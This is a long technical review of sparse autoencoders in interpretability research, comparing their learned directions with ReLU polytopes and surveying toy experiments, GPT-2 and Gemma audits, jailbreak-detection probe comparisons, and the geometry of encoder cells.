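The count of 20 directions against a million labels assumes that the dictionary contains one direction per feature, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may not learn that dictionary. The post *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the example of a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Later layers read colour and shape separately, so the model's own features are blue, red, square and circle. But an SAE with four latents can be sparser if it gives each of the four objects its own latent, because then one latent is active per input instead of two. Changing the weight of the sparsity penalty probably would not help, since the combined latents are sparser whatever the weight.

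This is the same problem that polytopes have, with one label for each combination, but SAEs do not always have it. Suppose each input has *a* features from one family and *b* from another. Separate latents need *a* + *b* active, while combined latents need *a* × *b*, so the combined ones are sparser only when *a* or *b* is 1. If three features are active in each of two families of nine, six of the 18 separate latents are active, compared with nine of the 81 combined latents, so a well-trained SAE should learn the separate ones. Even then, we can't tell from sparsity which set the network uses, because later layers might work with the combinations.

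*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) cites toy experiments in which SAEs learned combinations of features. Each input had one feature from each of two pairs, which can be thought of as two colours and two shapes. A small network stored all four features in two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. SAEs trained on the network's activations mostly learned the diagonals, which represent combinations such as "blue square".

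When colour and shape always had the same strength, learning the diagonals was hardly a mistake. Every activation lay on a diagonal, so the SAE's training data contained no evidence of the axes, as commenters noted and the experimenters accepted. But the SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly when the two strengths varied independently.

The L1 penalty can explain this. If the colour has strength a and the shape has strength b, separate latents have a total activation of a + b, which averages 1 when both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Diagonal latents have a total of √2 times the larger strength, which averages 0.94. The penalty is therefore lower for the diagonal latents, which are the wrong ones, though only by 6 percent. This difference comes entirely from penalising the size of coefficients. A penalty on the number of active latents would not favour either dictionary,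 since both nearly always need two to reproduce the activation exactly.

The experimenters then made three quarters of the inputs contain only a colour or only a shape. The SAEs found the separate features more often, though still not reliably. By the same calculation, separate latents now have a lower penalty, 0.63 against 0.77, so the remaining failures probably came from the difficulty of training rather than from the penalty. These experiments used only four features and two dimensions, so they can show that the failure is possible but not how common it is in language models.

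Leask and colleagues looked for it in GPT-2 small. They took an SAE with 49,152 latents and trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, to break each latent's decoder direction into a few parts. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four for each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. To test whether the parts were meaningful, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of a latent's parts and asked it which of five latents the parts belonged to. It chose correctly 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

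The test was fairly easy, because the four wrong answers were random latents, usually unrelated to the right one. The parts also explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions, so a latent like "Einstein" may be only partly a sum of general properties. Still, the meta-SAE's parts resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations, which suggests that larger dictionaries combine some of the parts that smaller ones keep separate. Directions have an advantage here over polytopes, because a researcher can try to separate directions that an SAE has combined, and no comparable method exists for polytopes.

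### New combinations

A compositional dictionary should also work on combinations missing from its training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested this for SAEs and for linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained to read one concept from a network's activations.

A small example shows why a linear probe can fail. Suppose three concepts have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and the training inputs contain concepts 1 and 2, or 2 and 3, but never 1 and 3. A probe at right angles to concept 2 can measure concept 1 perfectly on the first pair, and it also counts concept 3 as a negative amount of concept 1. This does no harm in training, where concepts 1 and 3 never occur together. But when both are present with strength 1, the probe outputs 1 − 1 = 0, as if concept 1 were absent.

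Only one pair of positive coefficients adds up to that activation, so a method that looks for a few active concepts can still recover both. But it has to use different formulas in different parts of the plane. Between directions 1 and 2, the formula for concept 1 must be unaffected by concept 2, and between directions 1 and 3, it must be unaffected by concept 3. Reading features correctly from superposition therefore requires dividing the activation space into regions, even when the features are directions.

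Barin-Pacela and colleagues did the same thing at larger scale with artificial data. They generated between 50 and 10,000 concepts, turned on a few at a time, and used a random matrix to compress them into fewer dimensions. Concept 1 appeared only with concepts from one half of the list in training, and only with concepts from the other half in the test. The task was to say whether concept 1 was stronger than 0.5, and guessing would be right half the time.

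They compared SAEs and linear probes with FISTA, an older algorithm that solves for each activation's coefficients separately in many small steps, whereas an SAE's encoder computes them in one pass. Given the true directions, FISTA was about 97 percent accurate on the new combinations at every size. When it also had to learn the directions, it reached 92 percent with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83 percent for linear probes. The SAEs had no consistent advantage over the probes. In a run with 100 concepts, 10 of them active, in 47 dimensions, every type of SAE did worse than the probe no matter how much training data it had.

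Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested which half of the SAE was at fault by keeping the decoder's directions and replacing the encoder with FISTA. They measured recovery by the correlation between the estimated and true strengths of the concepts, where 1 is perfect. The replacement barely helped, with scores staying between about 0.15 and 0.4, while FISTA scored 0.75 to 0.95 when the directions were also learned with FISTA. They concluded that the main problem is the SAE's dictionary, whose directions point the wrong way.

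TopK was an exception. With 100 concepts, its directions were close to the true ones, and FISTA scored about 0.87 on new combinations when it used them. TopK's own encoder levelled off at around 0.35 to 0.45 in another run of the same size, so in this case the encoder seems to have been worse than the directions. The advantage disappeared at 5,000 concepts, where TopK turned on about the right number of latents but only 3 percent of them were correct. FISTA could not learn good directions at that size either, which is discouraging because language models presumably represent many more concepts.

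These results are evidence against SAEs as a way of finding directions, but not against directions as units. Barin-Pacela and colleagues built the activations as sums of directions, and the right dictionary handled new combinations almost perfectly. Because they built the activations this way, the experiment cannot show whether activations in real networks are also sums of directions. Their tests on real language models used ordinary text classification, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. Averaged over eight datasets, probes on FISTA's coefficients were 95.8 percent accurate for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 94.6 percent for a TopK SAE and 95.6 percent for the raw activations. They expected this order, but the differences are small and don't directly measure performance on new combinations.

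*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) gives theoretical support for directions. Suppose that linear classifiers trained on a network's representations of some combinations of concepts must work on all combinations, and must give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set is used. For concepts with two values, the paper proves that each representation must then be a sum of one vector per concept, and that changes in different concepts must move it in directions at right angles. With 20 such concepts, which have 1,048,576 combinations, the proof applies even if the classifiers are trained on only 21, made up of one combination and the 20 that each differ from it in a single concept.

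The theorem assumes linear classifiers, so it does not rule out a network that combines concepts differently and reads them with thresholds. The requirement of right angles excludes superposition among these concepts, which is consistent with the failure of the linear probes above. Uselis and colleagues found that the image models CLIP, SigLIP and DINO meet the condition only partly, and that models closer to meeting it do better on new combinations of concepts.

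Researchers can also get the right parts by choosing the dictionary's concepts in advance. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) takes this approach and reports that the dictionary handles new combinations of concepts in the prompt representations of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator. This avoids the penalty's tendency to produce combined latents, but it works only for concepts someone has already thought of.

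### Should the parts be sparse at all?

One critic of SAEs argued that sparsity is the wrong thing to look for. In the critic's example, a network draws animals on request. Its early layers turn the request into 50 numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers draw whatever those numbers describe. These variables are highly compositional, since the right values could produce a unicorn even if the training data had none. They are not at all sparse, because every drawing uses all 50. An SAE trained on those layers would probably find "giraffe" and "elephant" instead, and with a larger dictionary "fat giraffe". These latents would be easy to interpret, but the network would not use any of them to draw.

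The reply was that a language model does many different tasks, but only about one at a time. It rarely has to represent both the height of an animal it is drawing and the mood of a Latin verb. The variables for a task may all be active during that task and still be sparse across all text, because the task is rare. An SAE also has a limited number of latents. If it used 1,000 for individual animals, it would have fewer for everything else, so it might learn the 50 variables instead.

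The reply is convincing about why sparsity should help at all, but less so about the choice within a task. The penalty still favours one active latent over 50, and only the shortage of latents favours using 50. That shortage eases as dictionaries grow. A thousand tasks with 1,000 combined latents each would need a million latents, far fewer than Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary has.

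## Why did most researchers adopt dictionary learning?

The two proposals appeared two months apart, and some of the same people worked on both. In September 2022, before the polytope paper, Elhage and colleagues listed three ways to deal with superposition. Researchers could build models without it, find the feature directions of an ordinary model after training, or reduce superposition during training and then look for the directions that remain. The second option, which they framed as a problem of sparse dictionary learning, does not affect the model's performance.

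They wanted these directions for safety reasons. They hoped to be able to say that a model would never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive, and a claim about every part of a model requires a list of its parts. A model that understands the world has to represent bad behaviour, so they didn't expect to prove safety by finding that a "deception" feature was missing. But with a full list, someone might show that such features play no part in particular circuits. They also warned that an account which holds only on a narrow range of inputs would not be enough. The affine map of a single polytope is local in this way, though they were not discussing polytopes.

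### From toy data to GPT-4

In December 2022, three authors of the polytope paper tried the second option. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, made artificial activations by choosing random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and adding up a few at a time. They trained a one-layer ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty on these sums, and compared its directions dⱼ with the true directions gᵢ using the mean max cosine similarity:

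(1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, dⱼ)

This score averages the best match for each of the n true directions, so 1 means perfect recovery. The researchers had thought the autoencoder might reconstruct the activations well using the wrong directions, and they were slightly surprised when this very simple method apparently solved the problem. It found nearly the right directions over almost a tenfold range of penalty strengths and with dictionaries from one to eight times the necessary size.

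The results on a real model were much less clear. The researchers trained dictionaries of different sizes on a six-layer language model and, since nobody knew its true features, checked whether the dictionaries agreed. They reasoned that dictionaries that had found the true features would agree, while wrong ones could differ in many ways. On the toy data, the dictionaries agreed once they were large enough, but on the language model they often learned quite different features. Sharkey later said he strongly suspected the language model dictionaries were undertrained.

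The toy data were also easy, with only two features per dimension. Commenters pointed out that most features might therefore pair up in opposite directions instead of interfering strongly with many others. Sharkey agreed that strong interference was clearly the right setting for real networks, and that its absence probably explained much of the mismatch.

The method still spread, and by June 2023 several people had repeated the toy experiment, including Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, according to *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Conjecture's code was proprietary, but a one-layer autoencoder is easy to write from a description. The polytope code also stayed private, because it relied on the company's internal infrastructure, and rewriting it would presumably have been harder.

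Two papers in 2023 supplied the evidence from language models that the first report lacked. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on small models called Pythia and scored the latents automatically. A language model read passages on which a latent was active and wrote a description, then used the description to predict the latent's activity on other passages. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. In early layers, latents scored far higher than neurons, random directions, or directions found by two standard statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank with depth and had almost disappeared by the final layer. The absolute scores were modest. The first five latents in one early layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57 and averaged 0.31.

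Cunningham and colleagues also showed that latents affect what the model does. Given a sentence in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives someone a snack, the model predicts "Bob". They ran the model on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", copied the values of selected latents into the original run, and measured how close the predictions came to those for Vanessa. They needed fewer changes to get equally close with latents than with PCA directions. This was persuasive because it linked the labels to the model's behaviour, which the clustering experiments on polytopes had not done.

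Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single MLP layer, but in much more detail, training their SAEs on eight billion activation vectors. One of the researchers rated neurons and latents without knowing which was which, and the median neuron scored 0 on a 14-point scale while the median latent scored 12. After that it was hard to deny that latents were easier to interpret than neurons. But neither paper compared latents with clusters of activations or polytopes, so the evidence favored SAEs over other ways of choosing directions, but not over ways of choosing regions.

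It was still unclear whether SAEs could handle large models. The December 2022 report included a tentative estimate that a model with 256 dimensions might hold over 100,000 features, and a warning that extracting the features of the largest models could cost more than training them. Sharkey later regretted publishing the estimate, because readers took it more seriously than he had intended. In 2024 Gao and colleagues trained their dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. In the same period, Anthropic extracted millions of latents from a production model, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published SAEs for smaller models that anyone could use (Bal, 2026, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*). Anthropic also released a demonstration in which it held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at a high value, and Claude 3 Sonnet kept bringing the bridge into unrelated answers. No one had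 produced comparable results with polytopes.

### Stated and unstated reasons

Sharkey explained the change in *Sparsify*, a 2024 research agenda. He judged a unit by how accurately it describes the network mathematically, how many objects the description needs, how well verbal labels for those objects predict behaviour, and how many words the labels take. He thought polytopes might describe the network's nonlinear structure more accurately than directions do, but that there were far too many of them. Clustering the polytopes had not fixed this, because it could not split a network's function into parts that combine. SAEs did well on all four criteria, although he said he had no formal reason to expect sparsity to produce short verbal descriptions. He left open the possibility that another way of grouping polytopes would be more compositional than clustering.

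One commenter doubted that SAEs give a shorter description of a network. A dictionary has more parts than the layer it describes and reproduces the layer imperfectly, and with enough latents there could be one for every input. Sharkey replied that the description should cover what the network does across a whole dataset. If each input has its own latent, that description grows with the dataset, whereas latents that recur in new combinations keep it short. This answers the objection about having one latent per input, but the commenter still thought that "part" and "active" needed proper definitions. The list of latents active on one input can be short even when the whole dictionary is very large, and it isn't obvious which length matters.

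Another commenter accepted the direction of the research but thought the field was overrating its progress. He offered to bet that small improvements to SAEs would not produce short, understandable explanations that recover more than 75 percent of the training compute behind a model's components. Sharkey replied that he was not fully convinced by SAEs either, but they were the best method available and researchers could still learn from imperfect methods. Sharkey had already written, after the two 2023 papers, that SAE latents were probably too fine-grained and might not be the features most relevant to what the network does.

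Other advantages, such as easier steering, probably mattered too, though Sharkey did not give them as reasons for setting polytopes aside. A researcher can quickly test a latent's label by adding the latent's vector to an activation or subtracting it. A polytope has no such vector, so to move an activation into a chosen polytope, a researcher has to satisfy thousands of threshold conditions at once and then choose one of infinitely many points inside.

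SAEs also need only lists of numbers from a network, so the same training procedure works on models that use GELU, such as Conjecture's language model, for which exact polytopes do not exist. Cunningham and colleagues mostly applied it to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. It can also run on the outputs of attention layers, although Sharkey did not think it gave a satisfying account of attention heads that do several jobs.

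Finally, the labeling work is easy to divide. Someone can label one latent, or have a language model label a million, without understanding the rest of the dictionary. This is only useful if the labels are meaningful, and much of the later criticism is about whether they are.

### Larger dictionaries and different seeds

Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that latents split as a dictionary grows. In their dictionary of 512 latents, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 latents had three for base64, one mostly for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Splitting could be harmless if it stopped at a natural level of detail, or if the larger dictionary just described the same features more finely.

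Leask and colleagues tested whether any dictionary size gives canonical units, which they define as unique, complete and atomic. This means that there is one correct set, that nothing is missing from it, and that its members do not break into smaller parts. When they moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, some could replace latents that the smaller SAE already had, but others improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Their meta-SAE broke the Einstein latent into more general parts, which suggested that the latents of large dictionaries are combinations rather than atomic units. No size they tried was clearly the right one, so they recommended choosing whatever size suits the task. That is sensible practical advice, but it gives up on the idea that the dictionary lists the network's own parts.

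Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. With 131,072 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of the latents appeared in both dictionaries. TopK SAEs depended more on the starting weights than ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. By the reasoning of the December 2022 report, dictionaries that disagree this much cannot both be right. Both could be partly right if the network has more features than either dictionary has room for, but then neither is the complete list that Elhage and colleagues wanted for safety claims.

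A network's weights completely determine its polytopes, so unlike dictionary features, they do not depend on a second training run or its random seed. This advantage is limited because the proposed unit was a group of polytopes, and the groups depend on the clustering algorithm and its settings. Single neurons are also determined by the weights, and that has not made them easy to interpret.

### Interpretability without training

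*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) compares SAEs trained on the activations of trained transformers with SAEs trained on the activations of transformers with random weights. An automated labelling pipeline gave both sets of latents similar scores across model sizes and layers, and the usual measures of SAE quality were also similar. If labels described what a network has learned, the latents from untrained networks should have been harder to label.

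One likely explanation is that text has structure before any network processes it. A random network still turns the same word into similar vectors, so an SAE can find a latent for that word, and "the word 'river'" is an excellent label for it. The result shows that a good score is weak evidence about what the network has learned, and scores of this kind were a large part of the case for SAEs in 2023. Latents in trained models could still be meaningful, since they may respond to more abstract properties that do not raise the score.

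Nanda raised much the same objection to the clustering experiments, arguing that similar inputs produce similar activations whatever the correct unit is. So this result doesn't support polytopes. The 2022 comparison of polytope boundaries found a difference between trained and untrained networks, but it had the weaknesses described earlier. Nobody has run the same test on both polytopes and dictionary features.

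### Practical tasks

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025), interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind tried to avoid arguments over scores by testing whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Some prompts contained kinds of jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safety training) that were absent from the training data. The researchers expected a classifier that used only a few interpretable latents to rely less on accidental patterns, and so to work better on new jailbreaks.

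Ordinary linear probes on the full activations were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier using one SAE latent could not fit the training data. A classifier using about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the probes on the new jailbreaks. After this and parallel work, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a broader comparison. It covered cases where SAEs might be expected to help, such as scarce data, unbalanced classes, incorrect labels, and test data that differ from the training data. SAE probes outperformed the other methods on some datasets. But when the experimenters chose among several methods for each dataset, adding SAE probes to the choices brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the experimenters describe being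 misled repeatedly by promising results that disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline. They had wanted SAEs to succeed, which makes the negative result more believable.

The usefulness of SAEs for steering is more disputed. *AxBench* (2025) found that simple baselines steered models better than SAEs did, but a later paper responded that SAEs can outperform those baselines.

A linear probe measures an activation along one direction. When it detects harmful intent almost perfectly, including on new kinds of prompt, this is evidence that a fixed direction can carry a useful meaning over a wide range of activations. So the DeepMind result counts against SAEs as a way of finding directions, but if anything it favours directions over polytopes.

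### The 2026 audits

Some of the failures above may follow from the training objective itself. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, extended the problem of combined latents, such as the one for "blue square", into a general result. They assumed that each activation is a sum of concept vectors of length 1 at right angles. If every latent stands for exactly one concept, then, under some further simplifications,

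D + R = the average number of concepts present

where D is the average squared error and R the average number of active latents. Suppose two concepts are always present together. A monosemantic SAE that may use only one latent has to leave an error of 1. A single latent pointing halfway between the concepts reproduces both with no error, so training prefers it. In general, the more often concepts occur together, the more it costs to keep them apart. Different architectures can change how an SAE pays this cost, but they cannot remove it.

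They also derived conditions that any valid measure of polysemanticity should meet, and tested existing measures on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. None of the widely used measures clearly passed. Automated labelling with a language model, the most expensive measure, did worse than much simpler ones. These results make average scores an even weaker reason for preferring one dictionary to another, though they don't show that the 2023 labels were wrong.

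Averages can also hide poorer results for the latents that matter most. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, audited more than 600 SAEs of seven types and ranked the latents in each by dominance, the share of the total activation that a latent typically contributes. One language model wrote an explanation of each latent, and a second model used the explanation to rank three passages by how strongly they activate the latent. Guessing would get the order right one time in six. The second model got it right 61.8 percent of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1 percent for the rest.

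The gap is only 2.3 points, and it was not significant in two of the seven types, one of them JumpReLU. It remained with longer explanations, with different language models, and in comparisons between latents that fire equally often. Automated labels are in doubt, but Zhang and Wang also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, and dominant latents again tended to mix concepts more. Even a small deficit is a concern because anyone tracing a model's computation will encounter dominant latents constantly.

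The dominant latents also had more near-duplicates, meaning latents whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with their own. In the median SAE, they had 1.64 times as many as the average latent. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessive words such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample but only seven times together, so a researcher would probably treat them as separate features. But their directions were similar, and adding either one to the model's activations made "aim" more likely by about the same amount. These latents differ mainly in where they fire. The regions where an SAE's latents fire can therefore matter even when their directions hardly differ, although the SAE defines these regions and they are not the network's own polytopes.

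Bal examined latents that match a known feature but do not respond to it. In a toy network with 22 well-represented features, every feature had a latent whose direction matched it closely. However, 17 of the 22 matched latents in a badly trained SAE, and two in a well-trained one, never fired when their feature was present. In good SAEs, this happens because networks sometimes store two features in opposite directions. The usual test ignores sign, so a latent for one feature also counts as a perfect match for the other. The encoder outputs only positive values, so the latent stays off when the second feature appears. A researcher could still steer the second feature by subtracting the latent's direction, but could not use the latent to monitor it. Bal also tested 83 concepts in GPT-2 and found matching latents for seven, one of which did not respond to its concept. Seven matches are too few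 to estimate how common the problem is.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) most directly challenged the original toy result from 2022, in which a basic SAE recovered nearly all the features. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading types of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 percent of them, even though their reconstructions explained about 71 percent of the variance. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that an SAE has found the right directions. The results probably differ partly because the 2022 data had only mild interference.

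### What remained of the case for SAEs

Defenders of SAEs no longer had to claim that latents were the true parts of a network. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the negative results mostly concern known concepts, and that SAEs are especially good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. The distinction fits the evidence well. A linear probe for harmful intent needs examples already labelled as harmful, whereas an SAE can suggest candidate concepts without any labels. A researcher can then collect examples of a candidate and train a probe to check it. This purpose is much more modest than listing every feature to rule out dangerous behaviour, so the dictionary can be incomplete, and it hardly matters if a different seed would have suggested other candidates.

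The larger ambition had also lost support. Smith and colleagues had turned away from fundamental SAE research. Sharkey still wanted to find a network's own mechanisms, but he had stopped looking for them in activations and had turned to decomposing the network's parameters rather than returning to polytopes. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2025), he said that he and his colleagues had made this change after noticing conceptual and eventually practical problems with SAEs.

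## What polytopes does a sparse autoencoder define?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with ReLU activations is itself a small ReLU network, with the latents as its hidden neurons, so it too divides activation space into regions and applies one affine map in each. An encoder cell is a region in which a fixed set of latents is active. It needs a separate name from "polytope" because its boundaries come from the SAE, not from the network's own neurons.

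*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) worked out the geometry of encoder cells using the spline theory that Black and colleagues used to argue for polytopes. Balestriero, who developed that theory with Baraniuk, coauthored *SplInterp*.

### One affine map per cell

ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK all take the list of values z = W_enc x + b_enc, leave some entries unchanged and set the rest to zero. If S is the set of latents that stay on, this amounts to multiplying z by P_S, a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each latent in S and a 0 for every other latent. The SAE's output is then

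x̂ = W_dec P_S (W_enc x + b_enc) + b_dec

While x moves around without changing S, nothing else in the formula changes, so the output is an affine function of x. With wᵢ for latent i's encoder row, bᵢ for its bias and dᵢ for its decoder direction, the same output is a sum over the latents in S:

x̂ = b_dec + Σᵢ (wᵢ·x + bᵢ)dᵢ

Each active latent moves the output only along its own direction. Inside a cell with |S| active latents, the output can therefore vary in at most |S| independent directions, so the map's matrix has rank at most |S|. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, picture the SAE as covering a curved surface of activations with flat patches.

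*Deep Autoencoders* (Cosentino, Balestriero and colleagues, 2020) showed that ordinary autoencoders, which squeeze data through a layer narrower than the input, also apply one affine map per region, and that the width of the narrow layer caps the rank of every map. An SAE's hidden layer is usually wider than its input, so the number of active latents caps the rank instead, and that number can differ from region to region.

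A ReLU latent is on where wᵢ·x + bᵢ is positive. This region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. A JumpReLU latent is on where the same quantity exceeds θᵢ, which is also a half-space but with a shifted boundary. A cell is the intersection of one half-space per latent, taking the "on" side for latents in S and the "off" side for the rest, so it is convex and has flat sides. JumpReLU adds no new arrangements of cells, because a ReLU SAE with each bias lowered by θᵢ has the same cells.

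### Three latents in a plane

A small example shows what the cells look like. Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the SAE has three latents, with values

z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂, z₃ = 1 − x₁ − x₂

Let the decoder directions equal the encoder rows, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and let b_dec be zero. The table lists all eight on/off patterns, each written with latent 1 first.

| Pattern | Sample point | Cell with ReLU | Cell with JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | Output in the cell |
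|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | (0.4, 0.4) | triangle | none | (2x₁ + x₂ − 1, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) |
| 110 | (1, 1) | unbounded | unbounded | (x₁, x₂) |
| 101 | (1, −1) | unbounded | unbounded | (2x₁ + x₂ − 1, x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
| 011 | (−1, 1) | unbounded | unbounded | (x₁ + x₂ − 1, x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) |
| 100 | (2, −0.5) | unbounded | unbounded | (x₁, 0) |
| 010 | (−0.5, 2) | unbounded | unbounded | (0, x₂) |
| 001 | (−1, −1) | unbounded | unbounded | (x₁ + x₂ − 1, x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
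| 000 | (0.4, 0.4) | none | triangle | (0, 0) |

Both SAEs have seven cells, but each is missing a different on/off pattern. The three values always add up to 1, so they can't all be zero or less, which rules out "all off" for ReLU, and they can't all exceed 0.5, which rules out "all on" for JumpReLU. The ReLU boundaries enclose a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), where every latent is on. The JumpReLU boundaries enclose a triangle with corners (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), where every latent is off and the output is constant. The point (0.4, 0.4) lies in both triangles, so all three latents are on in the ReLU SAE and none are on in the JumpReLU SAE, even though the two SAEs have identical encoder rows and decoder directions.

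The number seven comes from the formula given earlier for a single layer of neurons, which allows at most 1 + 3 + 3 regions for three lines in a plane. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) proves the formula for the plane by adding one line at a time. A new line crosses each of the m existing lines once. These crossings cut the new line into m + 1 pieces, and each piece splits one region in two. Adding three lines therefore takes the count from one region to two, four and then seven.

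Hyperplanes reach this maximum only when they are in general position, as *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* notes. With a JumpReLU threshold of exactly 1/3, the three lines in the example all pass through (1/3, 1/3), so the triangle shrinks to a point and only six cells remain.

An SAE with d latents has 2^d possible on/off patterns, but it may have fewer cells. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (2020) explains that each cell has a different pattern, but some patterns may have no cell. All 2^d patterns can occur only if there are no more latents than dimensions. An SAE with that few latents also has no bounded cells, so a bounded cell like the triangle requires more latents than dimensions, which SAEs usually have.

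For larger SAEs, most patterns are impossible, but the number of cells is still enormous. A ReLU SAE with 3,072 latents and 768-dimensional inputs can have about 2^2,487 cells, out of 2^3,072 patterns. No dataset could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Rejecting polytopes as units of explanation just because there are so many would therefore mean rejecting SAEs too.

### Jumps at the boundaries

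In a ReLU autoencoder, unlike a JumpReLU one, the maps on the two sides of a boundary agree at the boundary, because a latent's value is zero where it switches on. The maps of the network's own polytopes also agree at their boundaries, which was the reason for expecting neighbouring polytopes to have similar maps.

A JumpReLU latent switches on with the value θᵢ, so the output jumps by θᵢdᵢ. In the example, an activation moving right along the line x₂ = 0.2 enters the "all off" triangle at x₁ = 0.3. The output stays at (0, 0) until x₁ reaches 0.5, then jumps to (0.5, 0). The output of a TopK autoencoder also jumps when one latent replaces another. Budd and colleagues note that of the three types only ReLU gives a continuous output.

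The jump lets JumpReLU avoid shrinkage, but it also means that two almost identical activations can get clearly different reconstructions. So anyone grouping encoder cells the way Black and colleagues grouped polytopes could not assume that cells sharing a side have similar maps.

### TopK cells

TopK compares latents with each other rather than with fixed thresholds. With K = 1, only the latent with the largest value stays on, so the three-latent example has three cells. They meet at (1/3, 1/3), and the boundary between the first two is part of the line x₁ = x₂.

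These cells form a power diagram, which is a weighted version of a more familiar construction. A Voronoi diagram assigns each point to the nearest of several centres. A power diagram first subtracts a weight from each squared distance, so a centre with a larger weight tends to get a larger cell. Budd and colleagues take each encoder row wᵢ as a centre and give it the weight 2bᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖². The weighted distance is then

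‖x − wᵢ‖² − (2bᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖²) = ‖x‖² − 2(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) = ‖x‖² − 2zᵢ

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every latent, so the latent with the smallest weighted distance has the largest value. In the example, the centres are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), with weights 1, 1 and 4. Their squared distances from the origin are 1, 1 and 2. Without weights, the origin would lie on the border between the first two cells. Subtracting the weights gives 0, 0 and −2, which puts the origin in the third cell. This matches the latents' values at the origin, which are 0, 0 and 1.

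For larger K, there is one possible cell for each set of K latents, C(d,K) in all, though some may be empty. Budd and colleagues prove that these cells also form a power diagram, and that each cell's centre is the average of the encoder rows of its K latents. Changing one latent's encoder row therefore moves the centre of every cell that uses that latent, so a TopK SAE can produce only some power diagrams.

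Under TopK, the region in which a single latent is active can be non-convex. In one example with three latents and K = 2, latent 1 has the value 0.2 at the points (0.2, −0.6), (0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 1.4), which lie on a straight line. The other two latents have the values −0.6 and 1.4 at the first point, 0.4 and 0.4 at the second, and 1.4 and −0.6 at the third, so latent 1 is in the top two at the first and third points but not at the second. Its own value doesn't determine whether it is active. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this relative activation, as opposed to the absolute activation of ReLU latents. A label based on examples that activate a TopK latent therefore partly reflects which other latents were weak on those examples.

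Many TopK SAEs, including those in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), also apply ReLU, so at most K latents are on and none has a negative value. ReLU splits some of the cells along additional flat boundaries. The resulting cells are still convex, but they no longer form exactly the power diagram the theorem describes.

### The comparison with k-means

Once SAEs are written as one affine map per cell, they can be compared with much older methods such as k-means. K-means sorts data into k groups and represents each point by the mean of its group, choosing the groups to keep the total squared distance between points and their group means small. Budd and colleagues point out that this is a kind of autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a 1 for the point's group and zeros elsewhere, and whose decoder columns are the group means. An SAE extends k-means by letting the coefficients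 vary within a cell and letting several latents be active at once, so there can be far more cells than latents. Black and colleagues had already described clustering as dictionary learning with one active entry.

Budd and colleagues then asked how accurate an autoencoder could be if it could use any affine map at all in each cell. Suppose cell i is allowed a map of rank Kᵢ. The map with the smallest squared error on the data in that cell is

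G(x) = mᵢ + Σⱼ (uⱼ·(x − mᵢ))uⱼ

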